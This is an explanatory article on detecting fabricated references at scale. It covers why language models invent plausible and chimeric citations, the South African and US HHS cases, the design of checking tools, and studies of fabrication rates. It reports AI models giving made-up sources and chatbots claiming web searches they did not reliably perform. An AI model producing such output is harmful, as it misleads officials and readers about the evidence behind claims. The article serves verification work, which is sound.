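# Checking citations at scale to counter fabricated sources in public debate

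## What a citation check is for

Citation checking tests whether the sources cited in a text exist and whether they support the claims they are cited for. Editors, librarians and opposing lawyers have long done some of it by hand. The work has grown since large language models, programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece, began to produce reports, articles and letters to officials with reference lists. Some of the listed works do not exist, and others have little to do with the claims. Anyone with a chatbot can now produce synthetic argumentation, meaning AI-written argument with claims and sources attached, in quantities that readers cannot check by hand. Platforms, public agencies, publishers and newsrooms have to decide how much of it to check and what they can justifiably say after a check.

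### What a citation does in an argument

A citation links an author's claim to a source. A reference is the entry that describes the source, giving its authors, title, journal or publisher, year, and often an identifier such as a DOI, a registered code that leads to one particular document. The two can fail separately, since an author can describe a real paper correctly but cite it for a finding it doesn't contain.

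A citation lets a sceptical reader open the source, see how its authors reached their result and judge whether the claim holds up. Most readers never do this, but they still trust a claim more when it has a footnote, because it looks researched. That trust is reasonable up to a point, since nobody can open every source and a convincing fake used to take real effort. The faker had to know which people worked on the subject, where they published and what their titles sounded like. Language models have removed most of that effort, but readers still have the habit of trusting footnotes.

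### Why language models invent references

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating, from the text so far, which word fragment is likely to come next and picking one. Its developers train it by adjusting those estimates to fit an enormous body of text, much of which contains reference lists. References follow regular patterns. Certain surnames recur in certain fields, titles use familiar phrasing, and a journal's volume number usually rises by one each year. A model reproduces these patterns far more reliably than it reproduces any single reference. If thousands of authors have cited a paper, its details appear so often in the training text that the model will usually get them right. If the paper appeared there only twice, the model has learned the general form of such a reference and fills in likely details.

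Unless a developer has connected the model to a search tool, it generates references without consulting a catalogue. Its output is equally fluent whether or not the work exists. HealthDay (2026), a health news service, describes chatbot references with plausible titles, authors or journals that match no published paper. Any reference to a work that does not exist is a fabricated reference, whether a machine or a person made it up. A fabricated reference assembled from parts of real publications is called a chimeric reference. These are harder to spot because a search for the author finds a real person who works on the topic.

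Someone who asks a language model for a study showing that a programme works is likely to get a title that matches, because a matching title is a probable continuation of the request. A fabricated reference can therefore fit the claim better than any real publication.

### The four questions

A full check asks four things of each citation.

To find out whether a cited work exists, the checker looks for it in an index (a searchable database of publications, such as Crossref or OpenAlex), in a library catalogue or on the publisher's site. One good match is enough to show that it exists. A failed search is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because indexes often lack grey literature, such as reports, theses and web pages. A dead link is weak evidence too, since web pages move. According to HealthDay's summary, the Washington Post found that in the first version of the White House's 2025 "MAHA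 Report" on children's health, at least 21 links among the 522 footnotes were dead and, separately, several of the cited studies did not exist.

A checker needs to establish whether the work found is the one the reference describes. An identifier may lead to a different paper, or the title may be right and the journal wrong. People made such mistakes long before chatbots, so the checker has to decide whether a mismatch is a typing error or a sign of a chimera, a fabricated reference assembled from parts of real ones. An existence check, which tests whether the work in a reference exists, normally has to settle this too, because a near match doesn't establish that the cited work exists.

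A support check tests whether the cited work supports the claim. A person or program has to read both, because the source may concern a different population, support only a weaker version of the claim, or mention the idea only to reject it. A citation of a real work that does not support the claim is a miscitation.

*Is the source itself sound?* A source can pass every earlier test and still be unsound. It may be a retracted paper, a report from an organisation with a stake in the answer, or a machine-written web page with no evidence behind it. To judge this, the checker needs provenance, the recorded origin and history of a document or claim.

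The questions are roughly in order of how much work they take to answer, and many checks stop early. An editor who announces that "all references have been verified" may mean only that each one matched an entry in a database. To judge a check, a reader needs to know which of the four questions it answered.

### Seconds to write, minutes to check

A model writes a reference in a second or two. To check it by hand, a person searches for the title and compares the results with the reference. If nothing matches, the person tries variant titles, then the contents page of the journal issue, then the author's list of publications. If this takes five minutes on average, a list of 67 references would take about five and a half hours, and 10,000 public comments with three references each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's work. These estimates cover only checking that the sources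 exist, and reading them would take much longer.

A program can look up thousands of references in the time a person needs for a few. It helps most with references that match an index entry cleanly. People still have to check the rest, which take longer. A checker can confirm that a work exists by finding it once, but before calling it fabricated must look everywhere it might reasonably be, and the author's reputation may depend on the answer. The person who saves time by not checking references is also rarely the one who later has to check them. In two public cases from 2026, governments published the references and outsiders checked them.

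### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy and gave the public until 10 June to comment. Cabinet had already approved the draft for public comment, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The draft included plans for a National AI Commission, an ethics board and a regulator.

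South Africa's draft AI policy lasted a little over two weeks. According to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*, an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April to raise problems with it. The next day, News24 reported that the reference list included fictitious works and quoted experts who thought they were probably AI "hallucinations", meaning false output presented as fact. The department acknowledged discrepancies but at first maintained, as African Insider reported, that they did not affect the policy's substance. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. In Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), he says "the most plausible explanation" is that AI-generated citations were included without proper verification.

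News24 counted *at least* six fictitious sources in the 86-page document, though the figure in circulation is six out of 67. Malatsi's withdrawal statement confirmed "various fictitious sources" without giving a number. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the share at 10% or more of the references to academic sources, whereas six of 67 is 9%. The two figures are compatible if some of the 67 were not academic works, since six is 10% of 60. It is safest to say that journalists identified at least six fictitious entries, without assuming that the rest are sound.

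The department's first defence is worth considering, because a bibliography can list a work that no claim depends on, and removing that work would change nothing. But nobody could know whether this was the case without going through the text and checking what each entry was there to support, which the department had evidently not done. Malatsi took the harder view that the failure had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility. Months later, the minister summed up the lapse in the words used as the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. Ministers and officials had accepted the list as a sign of research that none of them had tested.

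Repairing the draft policy has taken far longer than checking its citations would have. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the formal notice of withdrawal is dated 12 June, two days after the comment period was due to end. By September the redraft was slipping to March 2027. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that in late November the officials rewriting the policy told members of parliament they had no mandate to brief them.

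### The US teen pregnancy grants

The American case dealt more fully with the third question, whether real sources support the claims. Congress funds local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy and reserves most of the money for replicating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new funding notices requiring grantees to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. It also cancelled most of the existing grants. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and SIECUS, a sex education organisation, sued in July.

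One of the plaintiffs' lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the articles that the department had cited for body literacy and reported the results in a sworn declaration. On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper adopted her count in an opinion. Of seven articles, five could not be shown to exist as cited. Two of these appeared to be "completely made up", according to the opinion as quoted in Pennacchia's *Mean Judge Won’t Let RFK Jr. Use Fake, AI-Generated ‘Studies’* (2026). The other three had not appeared in the journals named, though similar titles had appeared elsewhere. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) lists the remaining two as unchallenged, which does not establish that they are sound, because the plaintiffs had no reason to vouch for them.

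The count comes from one side's lawyer, but it is easy to test, and the government had the chance to rebut it. In Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the plaintiffs pointed out that the department had offered no defence of these sources.

HHS's *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026) states that adolescents who receive body literacy education make healthier decisions. To support this, the notice cites "Sex Partner Concurrency: Measurement, Prevalence, and Correlates Among Adolescents", attributed to L. E. Manhart and three co-authors in the *American Journal of Public Health* for 2011, with volume, issue and page numbers. A note beside the entry links the study to "adolescent sexual decision-making". The reference matches Crosscheck's description of one of the misattributed articles. The four authors are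 real, but the article they published was in another journal and concerned sexually transmitted infections among adults with more than one partner. Correcting the reference would not help, because the real article does not support any claim about educating adolescents. The title in the notice fits the department's claim better than the real one does, as one would expect if a model had generated it to support that claim.

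In another footnote, a careful reader could have spotted the mismatch from the title, without a database. The department wrote that girls who receive this education are much more likely to remain abstinent, but cited a review of how well fertility-awareness methods work "for avoiding pregnancy", which is a question about contraception. Public Citizen (2026), for the plaintiffs, argued more generally that even if the department had meant the similarly named real articles, they did not support its assertions.

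A third entry in the notice is a 2004 programme evaluation from the Life Issues Institute, an American anti-abortion group. It is typical grey literature, so a failed index search would prove little about it. If a checker found it, the fourth question would apply, starting with how the evaluators chose the girls they compared.

Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The attribution to AI is an inference from the pattern of errors. Nobody has published evidence of which tool the drafters used, if any, and HHS did not answer the Washington Post's request for comment. Crosscheck argues that the false references appear exactly where the law required proof and none existed. This is a persuasive account of why the footnotes mattered, but it does not show intent, because a drafter who innocently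 asked a chatbot for supporting studies would have produced the same pattern.

The citations were also only part of the case and took up one passage in a 61-page opinion. Cooper found the policy likely "arbitrary and capricious" mainly because the department had imposed conditions that it had not explained or that Congress did not intend. *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) granted the plaintiffs' request in part and blocked the new policy until a final ruling. NOTUS's *Judge Blocks Trump’s Abstinence-Only Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* reported that the order did not restore the cancelled grants. The parties were still filing motions in mid-September.

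### Comment floods and false signers

Many people expect synthetic argumentation to do the most damage in public comment, and the best-known recent episode there is easily mistaken for a citation problem. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, voted 7–5 against a rule to phase out gas-powered appliances. The agency had received some 20,000 emails. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that journalists, advocates and officials later concluded that an AI platform may have helped generate them.

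The agency examined language patterns and metadata, judged the emails suspect and asked about 175 of the senders whether they had written them. Five replied, and three said they had not. Those denials are serious because they suggest that somebody used real people's names without their knowledge. But three denials are too few to support conclusions about the other emails, and people with a grievance may be more likely to reply. The agency did not conclude that AI had written the comments. No one has shown that the emails changed the result, though many believe they did.

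Similar suspicions have come up elsewhere. In northern California, residents said they had never sent the comments on pollution rules that the Bay Area's air quality agency received in their names, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, called for the state's attorney general to investigate. In North Carolina, county commissioners suspected that an organised campaign was behind a series of similar emails supporting a gas pipeline.

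These complaints concern who sent the comments and whether a machine wrote them, not fabricated sources. Planning Magazine reports no invented study or report in any of the emails. A citation check on the South Coast inbox would not have answered the agency's question. To answer it, officials have to confirm that a person exists and meant to write, and South Coast is considering requiring human verification for every submission.

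An agency that receives a large number of letters with references will have to check the senders and the sources separately. If thousands of people send the same letter, the agency has only one reference list to check. Checking the sources is harder when a model writes each letter afresh, because every letter can have a different list.

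## Finding out whether the cited work exists

When every letter in an inbox has its own reference list, nobody can look up all the works by hand, so a program has to do most of the existence checks. The fullest published procedure is the one İlter (2026) used in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* to audit 50 survey papers about language models from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. İlter's first audit of the same papers had counted hundreds of sound references as fabricated, and the second explains how that happened.

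The program extracts each reference, splits it into fields and looks up any identifier. It compares the title registered under that identifier with the cited title, searches indexes by title, and assigns an outcome. It compares authors only if doubt remains.

### Extracting the references

Extracting references from the papers caused most of the errors in İlter's first audit. A PDF stores the position of each character on the page but often doesn't mark where one reference ends and the next begins, and software that reads it may drop spaces and join lines. When the space after a DOI disappeared, the first program looked up the DOI with the next words attached. No such DOI exists, so the program recorded the identifier as invented. Of the 154 citations it classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached and 33 had identifiers cut off partway. The program also mistook fragments of tables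 for references, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers.

For the second audit, İlter read the references from the authors' LaTeX files. LaTeX is a typesetting system that usually keeps each reference as a separate entry, so a program seldom has to guess where one ends. These files yielded 9,281 references, compared with 5,514 from the PDF text. Checkers should therefore use a source file, word-processor document or web page instead of a PDF when possible. Where only a PDF exists, İlter advises reporting failed extractions separately and checking a sample of the flagged references by hand before publishing any rate.

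The program then has to work out which words are the title and which are the authors. Citation styles vary too much for fixed rules, so in *HalluCiteChecker*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) use a small trained model that labels the parts of each entry, such as title, author, journal and date. Other developers use a large language model, which handles untidy lists better. In *RefChecker*, Russinovich recommends this for complex bibliographies but warns that one older model may invent DOIs. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that the same citation can produce different fields on different runs, and occasionally a different verdict. A checker should keep the original wording beside the extracted fields so that reviewers can see whether a flag comes from an error in the reference or in the extraction.

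### Resolving the identifier

If a reference has a DOI, İlter's program looks it up in the DOI system itself. Looking only in Crossref would miss some valid DOIs, because Crossref is one of several agencies that register them. arXiv, for example, registers its DOIs with another agency, DataCite.

If the DOI exists, the program fetches the title registered for it and compares that with the cited title. Anyone can attach a working DOI to an invented title, so a working link is weak evidence that the cited work exists. For an arXiv number, the program looks up the paper's title on arXiv. Authors sometimes rename a paper after posting it, and arXiv's lookup service returns only the latest title, so the program also compares the cited title with that of the first version.

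A failed identifier is weak evidence of fabrication. İlter found 41 real works cited with a faulty one. In 30 of these the number led to a different work, and in five the DOI led nowhere. Two more had numbers beginning 10.5555, which the Association for Computing Machinery displays like DOIs but which nobody has registered, so the citing authors had copied them correctly. The program therefore records the failure and keeps searching. The citation check in *MagTrace* (2026), a paper on tracing magnetic order through the scientific literature, also records separately whether the identifier resolves and whether the paper exists.

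*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for people who mark computing dissertations, recommends flagging a citation as soon as its DOI fails, its link is dead or no record turns up under any variation of the title. That is reasonable for a marker, who can ask the student about it the next day, but a newsroom needs to search further before it names an author.

### Comparing titles

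Authors drop subtitles and mistype words, so a program has to measure how similar two titles are. The usual measure starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string of text into another. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, gives the formula that converts this distance into a similarity ratio:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer title)

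Identical titles score 1, or 100%. One fabricated reference in İlter's audit adds "with GPT-4" to the title of Self-Refine, a 2023 paper on language models that revise their own answers. *Not the Example, but the Process* (2026) cites the paper as "Self-refine: Iterative refinement with self-feedback", which is 52 characters with spaces. If the extra words come at the end, they take 11 insertions and make a title of 63 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 11/63, or 82.5%.

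İlter counts 85% or more as a match and anything from 50% up to 85% as a partial match, so the altered title falls just short of a match. But some widely used software libraries divide by the combined length of both titles, which gives 1 − 11/115, or 90.4%, and the altered title passes. Anyone who sets a threshold, or buys a tool that has one, needs to know which formula it was set for.

A strict threshold flags careless but honest references, and a lenient one lets altered titles through. Whatever the threshold, a character count doesn't measure meaning. The made-up titles "Vaccination against malaria in rural districts" and "Vaccination against measles in rural districts" differ by six edits in 46 characters and score 87%, though they describe different studies. İlter therefore added a rule that every word of five or more letters in the cited title, apart from common function words, must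 have a close counterpart in the record. "Malaria" has none in the other title, so the match fails.

The program can also compare a title with part of another title, split at a colon or question mark, so that a sound reference doesn't fail the check because a subtitle is missing. Where it can, it compares titles only with titles rather than with whole references, because a whole reference that names a conference may match that conference's volume of proceedings.

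### Searching by title and comparing authors

If no identifier has confirmed the reference, the program searches Crossref and OpenAlex by title. Each index has gaps. Abbonato notes that Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications, that Semantic Scholar is strong in computer science and biomedicine, and that OpenAlex has the broadest coverage but uneven records. *MagTrace* also searches OpenAlex after Crossref because Crossref covers less older work. The checker should choose indexes to suit the subject, and try alternative spellings, missing subtitles and translated titles before it stops searching.

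İlter's program accepts a reference as verified once its title matches, without comparing author names, so a real title with invented authors would pass. The program compares authors only in a second pass, for references that were partial matches, were not found or had an identifier belonging to another work. In that pass it searches arXiv and OpenAlex by title again and checks the surnames of the first three authors on the closest record against the cited list.

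Neralla and colleagues make a strong case for comparing authors every time. They ran 100 known fabricated references through their tool, which scores how well each field matches the closest real paper, out of 100. Titles averaged 62, while authors, where the tool could extract them, averaged 8. Fabricated references tend to have believable titles and authors who wrote nothing similar.

Their tool nevertheless gives the title 60% of the total weight, authors 25% and venue 15%, and it substitutes the title's score for any field it cannot extract. One fabricated reference had a perfect title score, an author score of 33.3 and no venue that the tool could extract, so the missing venue received the full 15 points. The total was 60 + 8.3 + 15, or 83.3, and the tool labels anything from 80 upwards "verified".

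Author comparison worked much less well for İlter, singling out only two of nine chimeric references. The two studies differ mainly in what they tested. Neralla and colleagues submitted only fabricated references, so a mismatch with the closest record was always a correct warning. In an ordinary reference list, an author mismatch often means only that the index lacks the cited work and has returned another paper with a similar title.

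A wrong author can also have an innocent cause. İlter found a *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden under the name "Jo, A.", which matches the credit of the feature's illustrator, Paweł Jońca. A program that collects publication details probably picked up the wrong credit, and the survey's author copied it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, likewise does not count a reference as fabricated just for omitting authors or a venue, if its other details are correct and lead to the work.

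### Not found and not checked

Each reference in İlter's audit ends with one of seven outcomes. The last column below lists what a checker can justifiably say for each one.

| Outcome | When the program assigns it | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | An identifier or title search leads to a title at least 85% similar | The work exists, though its authors may be wrong |
| Metadata error | The work exists, but a cited identifier fails or leads elsewhere | The entry needs correcting |
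| Partial match | The closest title is 50% to 85% similar | Nothing until someone compares the authors and reads the entry |
| Identifier mismatch | The identifier leads to a different work and no search finds the cited title | A closer search and a question to the author |
| Not found | Every lookup finished and no title reached 50% | The work is absent from these indexes |
| Grey literature | The source is a web page, dataset, piece of software or similar | Nothing, because the procedure doesn't assess it |
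| Not checked | A lookup failed, or the entry had too little text to search | Nothing until the program tries again |

A program can easily record a reference as "not found" when it was never checked, because an empty reply from an overloaded server looks like one from a server that searched and found nothing. Indexes limit how many requests a user may send, and a check of thousands of references will reach those limits. During İlter's second pass, DBLP, a computer science index, refused automated requests, and arXiv's title search stopped partway through. The tool that Neralla and colleagues tested gives a throttled reply a score of zero, so a sound reference can be labeled "likely hallucinated" because the index was busy.

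The pseudocode that Abbonato published for CheckIfExist has a similar weakness. When a match looks doubtful, the program gathers the author lists from three indexes and marks as suspect any author who doesn't appear in all three. Read literally, this makes every author suspect if one index returns nothing.

The program should record whether each lookup completed or failed, save the replies, and retry the failed lookups later. Outsiders can then use the saved replies to repeat the check. The program should be equally cautious with ambiguous matches. *MagTrace* left 41 of 589 citations unscored because the closest title was too similar to reject and too different to accept.

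A reference missing from the indexes needs a wider search before anyone calls it fabricated. For *Testing Our Foundations*, a second reviewer searched bibliographic databases, publishers' pages, DOIs and the general web. The paper classes a reference as fabricated only if repeated searches failed and the entry contained details that the reviewers could show to be false. This is a good standard for any finding that names an author.

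A language model with web search can help with this. It is most useful when it finds something, because a person can open the page and confirm it. When it finds nothing, the checker needs to know what it searched for. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed in *CiteAudit* that general chatbots told to search the web did not reliably do so, and that users could not trace where the evidence came from. A checker should keep the queries and the pages returned, and should not count a chatbot's unsupported "no such paper" as evidence.

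### Two chimeric references

Nine of the 13 fabricated references in İlter's audit were chimeric.

One reference has a title that begins "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment" and names two tasks in multilingual language processing. It lists Zhang, Chen and Zhao as authors and the proceedings of a 2024 conference called EMNLP as the source. REPE is a real method, but Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou published it at a different conference, under a title that begins "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners". The reference also has a correctly formatted DOI with the publisher's correct prefix.

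The program first looks up that DOI. İlter doesn't say whether it resolves, but the program wouldn't verify the reference either way. If the DOI doesn't exist, the program notes the failure, and if it leads to an unrelated title, the program notes a mismatch. A tool that checked only the form and prefix would accept the DOI.

The program then searches by title. The real and false titles share some words, but these come at the end of one and near the beginning of the other, so a character-by-character comparison scores them far below 50%. The program marks the reference as not found or as an identifier mismatch, or as a partial match if another paper on the subject has a similar title. In each case the reference goes to the second pass, where comparing authors helps only if the search has found the real REPE paper, which the altered title makes unlikely. A person who searches the web for the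 acronym and the topic can find the real paper, see that its authors, title and venue all differ from those cited, and recognise the reference as a chimera.

The Self-Refine reference gives the real paper's arXiv number, 2303.17651, with an invented author list. A program that tested only whether the number exists would accept the reference. İlter's program also compares titles, gets 82.5% on the calculation above and doesn't verify the reference. Searching Crossref and OpenAlex can't raise the score, because the closest title there is the same one, so the result is a partial match.

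The real paper is easy to find in the second pass. Its first author is Aman Madaan, so comparing surnames should expose the false authors. But if whoever or whatever wrote the reference had kept the real title, the program would have verified the reference at the earlier arXiv step without checking the authors.

The second pass marked two of the nine chimeras as suspected chimeras, found no match for five, and classed two as variants, meaning that the authors were the same but the title was different. The Manhart reference in the American teen pregnancy notice has the same pattern as the two variants, so comparing authors would have supported it.

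Readers can't tell from a chimera alone how it arose. İlter considers the pattern consistent with a language model, but a person working from memory, or reference software filled from a faulty source, could produce some of the same errors. An honest mistake is less likely in some cases, such as a paper that attributed two real AI systems to "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa" and "Johnson, Peter; Davis, Emily".

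### How the checking tools are built

Developers have combined these steps differently in four tools. The ACL Anthology, listed in the table, is an archive of computational linguistics papers.

| Tool | Developers | Where it looks | What decides a match | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | Abbonato | Crossref, then Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | A combined score for title, authors, journal and year | Verified, partial match, mismatch or suspicious |
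| HalluCiteChecker | Sakai and colleagues | Stored copies of ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP | Title alone, at 90% | A list of suspect references, with an optional highlighted PDF |
| RefChecker | Russinovich | Five indexes, then a web search by a language model | Title, authors, identifiers and links | Fabrication likely, uncertain or unlikely |
| CiteAudit | Shi and colleagues | Its own record of verified references, then the web, then scholarly sites | Every field, with a strict rule for titles | Real or fake |

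CheckIfExist lowers its confidence when a reference's title matches but its authors don't. It takes the title score and subtracts half the amount by which the author score falls short of 100. The title of the Self-Refine chimera scores about 85 after the program removes capitals and punctuation. If none of the real authors appear in the reference, confidence falls to about 35 out of 100 before further penalties, low enough for the reference to stand out.

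HalluCiteChecker matches references by title and ignores authors. Sakai and colleagues argue that references usually give titles in full but shorten authors to initials or "et al.", and that many lack a DOI. The tool runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection, so an editor can check a confidential manuscript without sending it anywhere. Its core uses no generative AI, which some conferences forbid reviewers to use. The tool cannot detect a real title listed under false authors. Its default databases suit computer science best, so it would probably flag a sound reference to a law journal or a public health report as suspect, though users can add their own databases.

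RefChecker first applies fixed rules, which send a reference to web search if no index has it, if an identifier leads to another paper, if a cited link fails, or if fewer than 60% of the cited authors match on a reference with three or more authors. A wrong year or a slightly different venue is not enough. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) explain this choice in *Phantom References*, where they apply the tool to conference papers and count only works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong. Both chimeras would reach the web search, REPE because no index has that title and Self-Refine because of its authors. A language model then decides how serious the problem is.

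In CiteAudit, separate programs extract the reference, check it against references already verified, search the web, search scholarly sites and judge the result. The resource-intensive scholarly search runs only if the earlier steps leave doubt. The judging program labels the whole reference "fake" if one field is inconsistent, although it tolerates ordinary variations in names, venues and years. A real paper cited with a miscopied title can therefore receive the same label as an invented one, and an agency that repeated the label in public could accuse somebody of fabrication over a copying error. The design may also let chimeras through, because it immediately accepts a new reference if its overall wording is close enough to one already verified, without comparing the authors separately, and a chimera is by nature close to a real reference.

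CheckIfExist and RefChecker also offer corrected entries. These save time when an author has mistyped a page number, but when the reference is fabricated, they let the author replace it with the nearest real paper in one click. The list will then pass every existence check, though nobody has read the new source to see whether it supports the claim.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested the first three of these tools and two others on reference lists they had verified by hand. They advise treating the results as early warnings, because all the tools flagged many sound references. They also point out that general detectors of AI-written text are no use here because they never look up references.

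### When the sources are links, news items and reports

The evidence for these methods comes from scholarly papers, which have reference lists and DOIs and are covered by large public indexes. A public comment or social media post may have none of these. It may mention "a 2024 study from Stanford" in the middle of a sentence, or show a screenshot of a headline. The checker then has to find the citations first. If the post gives no title, there may be too little to search for, and the citation is best reported as "not checked".

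İlter's procedure would classify most references in such a text as "grey literature". In the audit, it set aside 261 references under that heading, and İlter identified another 79 by hand, which together were a small part of the survey papers' reference lists. In a letter that cites agency reports, charity websites and local news, such references could make up nearly the whole list, and a checker who reported that the program had found no fabrications would have checked almost nothing.

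A web source can be identified by its address. *HaRC*, a free tool for checking reference files, looks up books in Open Library, an online catalogue, and tests whether a cited web address opens and whether the page's title matches. The title comparison is essential because many sites redirect visitors from a deleted article to their home page, so the link still appears to work. However, a news site may block automated visitors or require a subscription, so a program can fail to open a page that exists. That result should be recorded as "not checked". The next step for a dead link is to search the publisher's site and a web archive, which may have an old copy.

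No equivalent of Crossref registers every news story or government report. The checker has to search the newspaper's archive, the agency's list of publications or a library catalogue, and may need to telephone the organisation. Newspapers also rewrite headlines after publication, so a low title similarity score is weaker evidence of fabrication for a news item than for a journal article. The byline, date and outlet can help to identify a story, but many reports name only an organisation as author, so there are no surnames to compare.

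## How often references are fabricated, and what a flag is worth

A checking tool flags references that may be fabricated or wrong. The share of flags that are correct depends partly on the tool and partly on the base rate, which is the share of all checked references that are fabricated. When fabrications are rare, most of even a careful tool's flags may be on sound references, because it checks so many of them. Published estimates of the base rate range from about four in 100,000 references to 95 in 100, mostly because researchers measured different things.

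### What models invent when asked

The highest figures come from experiments in which researchers ask a language model for references and look up whatever it returns. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, collected about 332,000 references from 13 models in 40 fields of computer science. They searched for each title and counted the reference as invented if the closest match was no more than 90% similar. By that measure, the best model invented 14% of its references and the worst 95%, and the rate over all models was 50%. The average was 29% in computational linguistics and 80% in digital libraries. References dated 2000 were invented 28% of the time and those dated 2025 almost always, presumably because the models' training text contained little about such recent papers.

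In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields, and they invented between 11% and 57% of the references they gave. All ten invented more when asked for "recent" work than for "seminal" work. When Naser gave the models the same topics without asking for sources, none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal reference. This suggests that models invent references only when asked for sources.

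The two experiments got very different results from similar models. GPT-5 invented 51% of its references in Xu and colleagues' experiment, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the same family, invented 11% in Naser's. The prompts, topics and matching rules all differed, so neither number is a general rate for a model. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. Xu and colleagues switched on web search for some requests and saw no consistent effect, but they reached the models through an outside service that may not have activated the developers' full search tools.

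These rates apply to text that goes straight from the chatbot to the reader. An author who asks for ten references may keep three, look up two of those and add thirty from a reference manager. The share of fabricated references that readers see therefore has to be measured in finished documents, and nearly all the measurements so far cover research papers.

### The rise above the old error rate

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (arXiv's counterpart for biology), SSRN (working papers by social scientists and lawyers) and PubMed Central (a public library of biomedical journal articles).

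Their program searched for each title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, such as web pages, which left 2.33% unmatched. Cleaning up badly extracted titles and searching again reduced this to 1.54%. The program looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it appeared there or if several papers had cited the same title.

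Some references that remained unmatched after these checks were genuine but missing from every index. The unmatched share had held steady from 2020 until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the rise above it, instead of sorting the references one by one. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued to December, they estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections for 2025.

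Subtracting the old level removes errors from the extraction or the indexes only if they stayed constant. If authors began citing more unindexed material after 2022, the excess would include some of it. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI writing, as one would expect if language models were the main cause. Their method also misses some fabrications, because it counts a real title with invented authors as a match, and also an invented title that several papers have already copied from one another. They therefore regard their total as a lower bound, which it probably is if the growth in unindexed sources was small.

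Most of the increase in unmatched references came from papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched, and few papers had mostly fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions got past its moderators. When the researchers traced bioRxiv papers to their published versions, 85% of the unmatched references remained.

This design estimates how often references are fabricated, but it cannot flag which of the unmatched ones are. An editor could use it to decide whether a problem exists, but not to write to an author about a particular reference.

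### The audit in The Lancet

Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University examined much of the same biomedical literature and did flag individual references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes their system, which took each reference that carried an identifier and compared it with the record registered under that identifier. When the two disagreed, the system filtered out likely formatting differences and searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the cited title. It classed the reference as fabricated if no database had the title, and as an ordinary error if the work turned up under a different identifier.

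Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes a check of 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. They contained 125.6 million references, of which the system could check 97.1 million. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The rate was one in 458 for 2025, and by the early weeks of 2026, up to 18 February, it had reached one in 277. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the total as 4,406. That is probably a transposition, since Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), from the lead author's own school, also gives 4,046.

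Zhao and colleagues estimated that 8,140 fabricated references entered PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years. Topaz and colleagues counted 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated.

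Much of the gap probably comes from the 28.5 million references that the Lancet audit left out because they had no usable identifier. An invented paper has no genuine identifier, so fabrications should be more common among the skipped references. A reader made this argument in a comment on Retraction Watch's article, citing a 2025 materials science paper with at least nine references whose DOIs led nowhere. The audit didn't cover that paper, but it would have left out such references wherever they appeared. The Lancet figure is therefore close to a lower bound. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues may count some real works as fabricated because the indexes lack them, so the true rate in biomedicine plausibly lies between the two, and nearer the higher one if the reader is right.

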